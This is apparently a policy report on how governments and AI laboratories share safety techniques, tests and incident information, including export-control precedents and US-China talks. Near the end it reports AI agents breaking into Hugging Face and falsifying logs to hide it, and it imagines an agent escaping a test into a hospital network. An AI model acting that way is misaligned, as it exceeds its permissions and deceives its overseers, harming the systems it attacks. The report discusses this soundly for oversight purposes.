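Reviewers can work much faster in an emergency. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some reviews that would normally have taken a year took weeks, and a few took hours. Reviewers worked overtime and put other countries' requests aside, so the speed depended on there being only one such emergency.

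President Trump ordered reforms in April 2025. The department began to carry out a plan of 33 actions that November and had completed 26 by May 2026. It expected to finish the rest by November 2026.

The reassuring figures are a poor guide to how the procedure would handle AI. The 70% are mostly repeat cases, whereas a new evaluation or safeguard would rarely have a precedent and would probably be among the slow cases. The department has a tool that could help, called an anticipatory policy. Officials decide in advance which groups of countries may receive a certain technology, so that a request doesn't start from nothing. They could do the same for AI by deciding now which kinds of test an allied institute may have.

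### Assistance to foreign nuclear programmes

The Energy Department controls the release of unclassified nuclear technology under its part 810 rules, which apply to advice and training as well as documents. In *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, the department describes the rules' purpose as helping peaceful nuclear trade while keeping US technology out of non-peaceful uses. The current version took effect in March 2015, according to the department's *10 CFR Part 810*.

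Under the rules, the Energy Secretary has authorised some activities in general, for anyone who meets the conditions, while others need specific authorisation. An American engineer can generally help with an ordinary power reactor in a country on an approved list, which includes most US allies but not China. Helping with the same reactor in a country not on the list needs specific authorisation. Assistance with the most sensitive activities, such as enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or making heavy water, also needs specific authorisation, even if the country is a close ally.

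The rules make special provision for safety, even when a country is not on the approved list, because an accident abroad may be urgent enough to justify a faster decision. An American company can help prevent or correct a radiological emergency at a foreign plant under international inspection if it notifies the Energy Department in advance and the department does not object within 48 hours. To advise on the safe operation of an existing civilian reactor under such inspection, the company needs the department's written approval, with a limit of 45 days. Neither route is open for the most sensitive technology.

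Specific authorisation involves more agencies. The Energy Department needs the State Department's agreement and must consult the Defense and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials consider whether the country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, whether it is party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts international inspections, how significant the assistance is, and whether the country could get comparable help elsewhere. The last factor rarely decides a case, but it requires officials to consider whether a refusal would achieve anything.

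The recipient's government must normally give written assurances that it will use the technology only for peaceful purposes and won't pass it on without US consent. Applicants wait while diplomats obtain these assurances. The rules set no general deadline for a specific authorisation, and approvals have often taken a year or more, though recent figures are hard to find.

An applicant also has little recourse against a refusal. Counsel Stack's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* lists the 16 sections of part 810, including one on revoking an authorisation but none on appeals. Policy can change faster than the rules. In October 2018 the Trump administration tightened its criteria for nuclear exports to China, and TerraPower, a US reactor company, gave up its plan to build an experimental reactor there.

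Part 810 excludes public information and fundamental research, so a nuclear physicist can publish an unclassified finding without asking the Energy Department. For a time, virologists in Europe also seemed able to publish their findings without asking their governments.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu very rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus to pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, had done a similar study. The US government had funded both studies. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

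The case is the closest precedent for licensing a scientific method. The dispute was about a written explanation of how to do something, and neither team wanted to export a virus or a product to anyone in particular. Scientists wanted the explanation for disease surveillance. Security officials feared someone would use it to start a pandemic.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish them without detailed methods and that approved researchers receive the full versions, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. The board's chair said the likely harm from full publication outweighed the benefits, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The board had never before asked for cuts to a paper. It could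 not enforce its advice, but the researchers accepted it under protest, Dutch ministers told parliament in a February 2012 letter (Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012)).

Unlike the US government, the Dutch government used export controls. It did so because an export licence seemed to be the only instrument it had, according to an August 2015 slide presentation on the website of UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. The EU's dual-use regulation listed the virus, and Dutch officials held that sending detailed information about it outside the EU also required a licence. Fouchier might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

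In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together influenza and public health experts and representatives of the two journals in Geneva to discuss the papers. The meeting needed a licence from the Dutch government, which issued one with strict conditions so that a small group could discuss the details. The group concluded that publishing the papers in full, after a review of safety and security, would be better for public health, and that a shortened paper would have no added value. In March the ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that nobody at the meeting had been an expert on security or the spread of weapons. They wanted those issues examined before they decided.

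The American board changed its mind on 30 March, after seeing revised manuscripts, and backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. On 23 April the Dutch government held its own meeting of 30 experts, this time including specialists in security and non-proliferation. The organisers didn't ask the experts for a recommendation, as the Tweede Kamer later heard.

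Fouchier applied for a licence on 24 April, again under protest, and received it three days later. In the letter announcing his decision, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, the responsible minister cited the American board's new advice and the US government's acceptance of it (Bleker, 2012). Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June, and both are now free to read.

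The three days were a small part of the delay. About nine months passed between the Malta conference and Fouchier's publication, and nearly all of the argument took place before he applied. A Dutch refusal might also have achieved little once Kawaoka's paper was out, although many people considered Fouchier's more sensitive.

### The Dutch court rulings

Fouchier and his employer went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. According to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Fouchier relied on the EU regulation's exemptions for "basic scientific research" and for information in the public domain. He argued that he was studying the basic genetics of how a virus spreads through the air, that he had only applied published techniques systematically, and that scientists already knew the mutations from earlier pandemics.

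In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, reading both exemptions narrowly. It held that the work was not basic research under the regulation because making the virus airborne was a practical aim, and that combining known steps in a new way could produce information that was not yet public. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that future Dutch studies of this kind would also need a licence.

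The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received his licence with no conditions attached, so a judgment in his favour could not have improved his position. The court held that he couldn't seek a judgment just because it might matter in future cases, and that the lower court should not have heard the dispute. The UNODA slides date the decision to 22 June, while Charatsis gives 18 July in his text but records in a footnote that the judiciary published it on 15 July. The judges may have ruled in June and published the decision later. The 18 July date is probably a mistake, since that day was a Saturday.

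The case therefore produced no binding ruling on whether a government can require a licence to publish a method. The Dutch government concluded that the outcome left its system intact. In a written parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), the health minister said that researchers must check before publication whether they need a licence, and that a licence requirement is not in itself a ban.

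The same paper would have had a stronger claim to exemption in the United States, where the exemption depends mainly on whether the researchers intend to publish. The European exemption depends on the aim of the research, so a project with a practical purpose can lose it. Most AI safety work has a practical purpose. A new way to make models refuse dangerous requests, for example, would be hard to describe as basic research in the sense the Haarlem court adopted. A European laboratory is free to publish such a method for now mainly because no control list names it, whereas H5N1 was already on one.

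### The procedures compared

The table compares these three procedures with the two for encryption and intrusion software. Because the Netherlands had no special procedure for papers, the H5N1 column describes what happened in that case.

| | Military information | Nuclear assistance (part 810) | H5N1 paper | Encryption (ENC) | Intrusion software (ACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The department that owns the information, or a committee for exceptions | The Energy Department, with the State Department's agreement | A Dutch minister | BIS, after a review that includes a coordinator at Fort Meade | The exporter, or BIS if a licence is necessary |
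| What they examine | US interests, the recipient's security and the benefit in return | The country's treaty commitments, the sensitivity of the help and other suppliers | Benefits for health and science against security risks | The product's encryption and the type of recipient | The item, the recipient and the purpose |
| Deadline | 10 days for the committee, often none for other reviewers | No general deadline, but 45 days for reactor safety advice | The decision took three days | 30 days, not counting time on hold | No waiting period |
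| Conditions on the recipient | Must protect the information and use it only for the agreed purpose | Peaceful use, and no transfer to others without US consent | None on readers, but strict ones for the WHO meeting | Tighter limits on many foreign governments | No use on a system without permission, and tighter limits on many governments |
| Appeal | No formal appeal, but the recipient can revise its request | None in part 810 | To the ministry, then the courts | Within BIS, with very little review by courts | The same, if BIS refuses a licence |
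| Published work | Stays classified even after a leak | Outside the rules | Needed a licence before publication | Mostly outside the rules | Outside the rules |

### What would work for AI techniques

The five tests in the disclosure policy are a sensible start for an AI technique, especially the one that limits a release to what its purpose requires. For the cyber test, that might mean sending the institute the tasks but not the instructions for getting the best performance from a model. It would also help to split reviews by content, so that cyber specialists could review some tasks in a mixed package and biologists could review others.

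An AI version of Part 810's fast route for safety would suit a laboratory that discovers a serious weakness in a foreign developer's model. The laboratory could proceed if officials did not object within 48 hours, which is short enough to be useful. But someone would have to define an AI emergency, and officials might object to every notice to gain time.

The temporary licence for the WHO meeting is perhaps the most useful part of the H5N1 case. It allowed experts from several countries to read the sensitive details before anyone decided whether to publish. A government could let a few named researchers study a new jailbreak on the same basis. Such a licence only works for a small group and a short time, and the Geneva experts thought scientists might need a permanent arrangement for this kind of sharing.

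Other features depend on one government owning the information. Under the disclosure policy, the official who approves a release must represent the body that originated the information, and that body can refuse. No official has that role for a method that two American companies and a British one have each developed. If the US government refuses one company's request, the others may still publish. The H5N1 case had the same weakness, even though it involved only two teams.

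The nuclear rules suit technology that changes slowly. A reactor design can stay in use for decades, so a company can wait a year for permission and still have something worth exporting. If an AI laboratory waits that long to share a safeguard, it may have already replaced the model the safeguard protects, and the recipient may have found the method itself. The promise not to pass technology on is also harder to rely on for AI, because inspectors can visit a reactor but can't see whether an engineer has explained a training method to someone at another company.

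Licensing at the point of publication fits AI worst of all. When an exporter applies to ship a virus, the Dutch authorities check who will receive it and whether the stated use is legitimate. Anyone could read Fouchier's paper once it was published, so officials had to weigh its effect on the whole world. They had months to do so because journals take months to review a paper and because Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference. AI researchers often post a paper online the day they finish it. A government could examine such a paper beforehand only if the authors chose to tell it about the research.

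## Choosing what to release, to whom and on what terms

A government or laboratory that can lawfully share a technique still has to decide how much of it to share. It has at least seven options short of complete secrecy and can choose a different one for each part of a package. For example, a laboratory might publish the cyber test's scoring program but give the tasks only to an allied institute.

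### Seven options

| Option | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | People everywhere, since any developer can adopt the technique | The sender's lead, and any chance to change its mind | A rival gains capability, or developers train on a published test |
| Publish the finding but not the working detail | The prompts, data or settings that someone would need for misuse | Outsiders can't repeat the work or find its mistakes | A skilled reader works out the rest |
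| Delay | The time needed to fix a flaw | Other developers go without the technique in the meantime | Somebody else publishes first, or nobody ends the delay |
| License code to vetted users | The sender's control over who has the code | Staff time for vetting, and the exclusion of small users | An approved user leaks the code or misuses it |
| Share with allied institutes | Secrecy from rivals | Companies may stop trusting institutes with their information | The least secure institute leaks it |
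| Run the test and return only results | The questions and the grading key | The recipient doesn't learn to test models itself | The recipient doesn't believe the result |
| Share risk-management practice only | All technical content | Technical faults stay unfixed | The recipient adopts the paperwork and changes nothing else |

Institutes and developers disagree about whether to share information by default. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends as much transparency as possible, with specific exceptions for dangerous material. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed the opposite default for biological safety evaluations of AI. Under its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, information should circulate more widely only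 when there is high confidence that this won't cause harm. The two would agree on most clear cases. In doubtful cases, the Canadian rule requires whoever wants secrecy to justify it, which seems right for most techniques. The developers' rule suits biology, where one mistake could cause great harm.

RAND accepts that even sharing only risk-management practice could encourage a rival to deploy AI faster. But sharing can also benefit the sender. All three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could have learned from how that reporting worked there.

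### What institutes and developers share now

Government-backed bodies give away much of their general software. The UK's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot* are both open platforms for running evaluations. A foreign institute that downloads one still has to supply its own questions. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should by default share this kind of infrastructure with their foreign counterparts, along with standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.

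Those counterparts belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in 2026 as they completed their first guidance document, which is public. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and improve a model's performance during a test. Bucknall and colleagues considered that last subject especially sensitive, but the members evidently think general advice on it is safe to publish.

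The network has also run three joint tests. The third, with results published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the test's subjects. The UK, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI's list of participants does not include the United States. But the United States hosted the network's San Diego meeting in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI testing body will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

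Members share much less of what goes into a dangerous-capability test. Thurnherr puts sharing detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area", to be decided case by case, because the methods may include instructions for getting a model's best performance. She would not share the results of tests on unreleased models with the whole network. Companies often give institutes access voluntarily and may withdraw it if a competitor learns what a new model can do. She would still consider sharing such results with one trusted ally.

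The Frontier Model Forum divides biological test information into three tiers:

- The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings and one sample question with any hazardous detail removed.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, get the detailed methods and a full description of the threat.
- Only those who need it for a decision, such as the model's developer or a security agency, get specific vulnerabilities and private question sets.

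The tier can change with a test's result. If a test finds that a model has a dangerous ability, developers may publish little more than an overall risk level. If they claim that the model lacks the ability, some experts want them to publish more than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. Developers can also disclose a vulnerability once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Many experts wanted to publish techniques for improving a model's performance in a test, but the Forum kept the details in the middle tier because there was no consensus.

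### Foreign access to restricted cyber models

The clearest recent examples of licensing to vetted users involve models rather than techniques. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic also offered trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had built to help participants find flaws, so the programme covers techniques as well.

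Vetting of this kind gives defenders limited time. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. When it made that estimate, the early participants had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The benefit depends on whether they repair those flaws before attackers get similar models.

Allied governments learned that their access could depend on the US government as well as on the developer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Glasswing. The US government imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic's newer models 11 days later. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick restored access for "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations. In Axios' *Trump puts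 allies on notice* (2026), an official from the United Arab Emirates asked that trusted partners help design such controls rather than simply have them "imposed".

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners did. The licence requirement lasted only 18 days, so it can directly explain only a small part of the wait. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*. The same article reports that the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request access to the riskiest models since 2 August. A developer that sells in Europe may therefore not be free to refuse.

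OpenAI has gone further with allied governments. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, a Ukrainian ministry, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all of them. In a wider review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI sells its models and chose which results to report, but others can inspect the published fixes.

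unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that US public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service if they pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions. Members of an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the members have repaired.

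### How a recipient can trust a result without seeing the test

A recipient that gets only a score has to trust that the questions measure the right ability and that the sender graded the answers honestly. The Canadian institute recommends explaining to the recipient how the evaluators built and validated the test, and including some invented sample questions and a statement of any conflict of interest. It also recommends reporting a margin of error. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

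A sceptical recipient can also check the sender's test. It could make 10 versions of a small model, train five of them on extra biology texts, and submit all 10 without revealing which are which. If the sender's scores put those five on top, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random ranking has only a 1 in 252 chance of doing so. This would show that the test detects knowledge of biology, but not that it detects the ability to help with a weapon.

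To guard against cheating, the sender can commit to the questions before the test by giving the recipient a code computed from each question and answer. Any later change to a question would change its code. An inspector both sides trust then picks some questions at random, compares them with the codes and judges their quality. If 10% of a large set were faulty, an inspector who looked at 20 questions would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

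Where the test runs also affects what each side exposes. If the recipient hosts the model and lets the sender query it remotely, the recipient can record every question, although it won't see the grading key. If it sends the model to the sender, it risks losing control of the weights. The two sides could instead put the model and the test into a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such an environment can keep test data private, but two governments would also have to agree on who builds and inspects it.

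### What a sender can check

A sender that hosts a tool on its own servers can see every request and cut off a user who breaks the rules, but the recipient has to reveal what it is testing. If the sender hands over the files instead, it has to rely on contracts, visits and indirect evidence to enforce its rules.

Holding some questions back probably gives the best evidence of how a recipient used a shared question set. Suppose a laboratory splits 400 questions at random, sends 200 to an institute and keeps 200. If a model from the institute's country later gets 80% on the shared half and 55% on the other, its developer has very likely trained on the shared questions. A small gap could be due to chance. The comparison also would not detect a developer that used the test as a guide to improve the model's cyber skills in general, because its scores would rise on both halves. The laboratory can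 put a different harmless mark in each recipient's copy to trace a leak.

After sharing a training method or advice, the sender has almost no way to check how the recipient uses it. A promise about use still has some value, because the sender can end the relationship if they learn of a breach. But nobody should approve a transfer that would be acceptable only if the recipient kept such a promise.

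### An alignment method already in print

Suppose a US laboratory has published a method like DPO in enough detail for a competent engineer to use it, and no control-list entry covers the laboratory's unpublished code.

The laboratory should offer an ally the code, its settings and some training, after checking that the recipient isn't a restricted organisation. The ally could get most of this from the paper, and with help it is more likely to use the method correctly.

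When the recipient is a rival, the laboratory should leave the paper public, because restricting it would achieve nothing, and should publish any corrections for everyone. It should not give the rival private coaching, unpublished settings or its data on which answers people prefer, because that help could still save the rival months.

Two findings would change this advice. If a before-and-after test showed that the unpublished settings made models safer but no more capable, the laboratory should publish them too. If the method turned out to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, training the ally's staff would reveal much more than the paper did, and the laboratory should review the training as a new release.

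### A CBRN question set

We assume that the set includes real answers about making weapons, that the ally's institute has staff with security clearances, and that the laboratory can get the separate permissions required for different subjects.

An ally should get the results and supervised access to the question set, but no copy. The laboratory could test the ally's models at a secure site and let a few named specialists read the parts it has permission to show them. It can immediately send a description of how it built the set, with invented examples. If the ally already had equivalent material, the two could exchange copies of some parts, since each would learn little from the other's. If the ally couldn't protect the questions, it should get only the results.

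The laboratory should not give a rival the test set or offer to test the rival's unreleased models. The rival would probably refuse to hand those models over, and scores by subject would show it which were most useful for weapons work. A government like China's has its own weapons scientists, so it may learn little from the test set about making a weapon, but it could learn what American experts know. Each extra copy also gives terrorist groups another chance to get the answers. The laboratory can instead point the rival to public guidance on building such tests and let it write its own.

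The answer changes somewhat if the rival's developers publish their weights. The laboratory can then run the questions on its own computers without anyone's cooperation. If it finds that a model gives serious help with a weapon, it should consult its government and warn the developer of the overall finding, without sharing the questions or the model's answers. The warning would be most useful before the developer releases a larger model of the same kind.

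### An unpublished design for protecting model weights

We assume that the design adds nothing to a model's abilities, that the laboratory relies on it for its own models, and that no outside expert has yet tried to break it.

The laboratory should first pay specialists to attack the design. After checking the encryption rules, it can then share the design in confidence with allied developers that hold valuable weights. It should leave out its keys, its network layout and the names of staff with access, because an ally doesn't need them to build its own version.

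A rival should get only published security standards for now. A Chinese developer with better security would be less likely to lose a dangerous model to criminals, which would benefit everyone. But an unpublished and untested design may have weak points, and a rival that found one could use it to steal models from the laboratory that shared the design.

The attack test could reverse this. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. If the design is secure against such an attacker, the laboratory loses little by publishing it, and publication would help both allies and rivals. If the design is secure only while its details stay secret, the laboratory should share it sparingly, even with allies, and look for a better one.

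### Signs that a decision was wrong

The laboratory or agency should write down what it expects when it makes the decision, including how long it thinks a restriction will hold. Otherwise it can explain away almost any outcome. These signs would justify another look:

- **The method appears elsewhere within weeks.** One early appearance is weak evidence. If a method stays exclusive for 12 months on average, the simple model of the exclusive period gives about an 8% chance that it gets out in the first month. If that happened to three methods out of five, the estimate of 12 months would almost certainly be too high, and the restrictions would be costing more than they gained.
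- **Foreign staff leave safety work.** Researchers change jobs for many reasons, so the laboratory should compare their departures with those of American colleagues and with the years before the restriction. It should also count the people who turn down job offers, because they won't appear in the figures on departures.
- **The recipient uses the material to raise capability.** Evidence could include a large gap between shared and held-back questions, or a paper in which the recipient credits the technique for better general performance. A stronger model on its own proves little, since most developers' models improve every year.
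- **The recipient has an accident that the withheld technique would probably have prevented.** This counts against secrecy only if the recipient would actually have used the technique.

Each restriction should have an expiry date that forces somebody to review it, since a restriction that turns out to be too strict is easy to lift. A release can't be undone if it turns out to be too generous, but the sender can stop providing updates, advice and new questions, which gives a recipient that still needs them a reason to keep to the terms.

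## Exchanging evaluation methods between the United States and China

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say what the practices were. They could range from a harmless checklist to sensitive material, such as the questions used to test models on weapons.

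### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments recognised the need for formal talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The choice of delegates may partly explain this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two sides also had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two delegations could agree that models need testing, but they would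 have had trouble discussing how to test them.

Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

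The Trump administration took up the subject at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, but by then "best practices" referred to security and access rather than evaluation methods. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that Bessent wanted a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, which suggests spreading US practices more than exchanging methods with China.

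In September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. When Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

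The governments then published nearly identical accounts. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says another exchange will take place "by November 2026". China's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and says the exchange will take place "in November".

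Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

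Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
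| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expects it | Published reports of the Shenzhen account mention only communication and coordination |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | AI should stay under human control, with no military limits named |
| Joint guardrails | Agreed, according to Trump, without details | Both sides should work together to prevent security risks |

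Only the first two rows are based on written statements from both governments, and even the incident channel is unfinished. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes it as an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism whose scope and operation are unclear. The exchange of testing practices is only an American expectation. None of the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describes either side handing over a test or procedure.

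### What "best practices" could include

The two sides may not mean the same thing by best practices. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix TV, translates Bessent's phrase as an exchange of 测试规范, or testing norms or specifications. A specification can be much more detailed than a best practice.

The cyber test from the earlier sections could be shared at any of six levels, from least to most sensitive:

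| What one side shares | Example | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| When to test and who decides | Test before release and again after major changes | Very little |
| How to report results | State the number of attempts and the margin of error | Very little, since much of this is public |
| The result that stops a release | Hold back any model that completes half the tasks | What the sender fears, and a limit on how capable its released models are |
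| How to get a model's best performance | Prompts, tools and settings | Methods that may improve the recipient's own models |
| Scores of particular models | An unreleased model completes 40% of the tasks | How far ahead or behind the sender is |
| Tasks and grading key | The full test package | Material to train on, and possibly dangerous information |

The third level can indirectly reveal information about a model's score. If Washington told Beijing that it holds back any model that completes at least half the tasks, and a US company then released a new model with official approval, Chinese officials could infer that the model had scored below 50%.

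The second level is more valuable for safety than it may appear. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. If the tester allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two institutes could therefore run the same test on the same model and reach opposite conclusions about its safety. They could prevent this by agreeing on the number of attempts, without revealing any prompts or tasks.

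A joint exercise could go a little further without either side sharing its questions. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an American and a Chinese institute could each download the same five models, run their own private tests and compare the rankings. Two unrelated tests would have only a 1 in 120 chance of producing the same order. Matching rankings wouldn't prove that both tests measure the right ability, since both might measure general capability instead. But a large disagreement would show that at least one test needs work.

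Any choice beyond the first two levels would also have to get past the licensing and disclosure procedures described earlier.

### What an incident report gives away

The incident channel could also transfer techniques, although both governments describe it as a way to send warnings. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA cites this case and a later breach of an Australian government health portal as examples of what the channel might be for.

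Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese hospital's network. The hospital needs to know when it happened, which addresses the agent used, what traces to look for and whether the agent is still running. A fuller report might explain the software flaw the agent exploited, which the Chinese government could use against other networks. It might also explain how the laboratory noticed the escape, which would help both someone trying to run an agent undetected and a Chinese laboratory trying to monitor its own agents.

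If the sender leaves out the flaw, the hospital won't know to fix it. US export law wouldn't necessarily prevent the sender from including it, because the intrusion-software entry exempts technology shared for incident response. The sender would therefore often have to decide for itself how much to disclose. It would be sensible to send the addresses and traces at once and the flaw after American companies have had time to fix it, unless it still puts the hospital at risk.

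Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be likely to meet it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but might not involve the kind of harm Chan describes.

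A low threshold gives earlier warning but produces more reports, and each report reveals something about what a laboratory's agents can do. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in a period of tension, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. This concern is reasonable, because the nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s ended over allegations of spying.

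### How much each side wants to share

Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the US technological lead with China. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also called for care with the technology. The next day he announced joint guardrails, which doesn't quite contradict this, since he may accept a bargain with one rival and still reject rules for everyone. Bessent has described the talks in a similar way from the start, saying in May that the two sides could have them only "because we are in the lead".

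In September Xi said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Because China is behind, it would gain more from an open exchange, so American officials have reason to discount his appeal. Chinese observers are sceptical of American motives. The economist Cui Fan told Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

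Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still sees some value in talking, because it may help each government understand the risks better. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk is the "low-hanging fruit".

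A group of scientists met in Venice in September 2024 and called for international research on AI safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. The group included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

### Is non-technical exchange enough?

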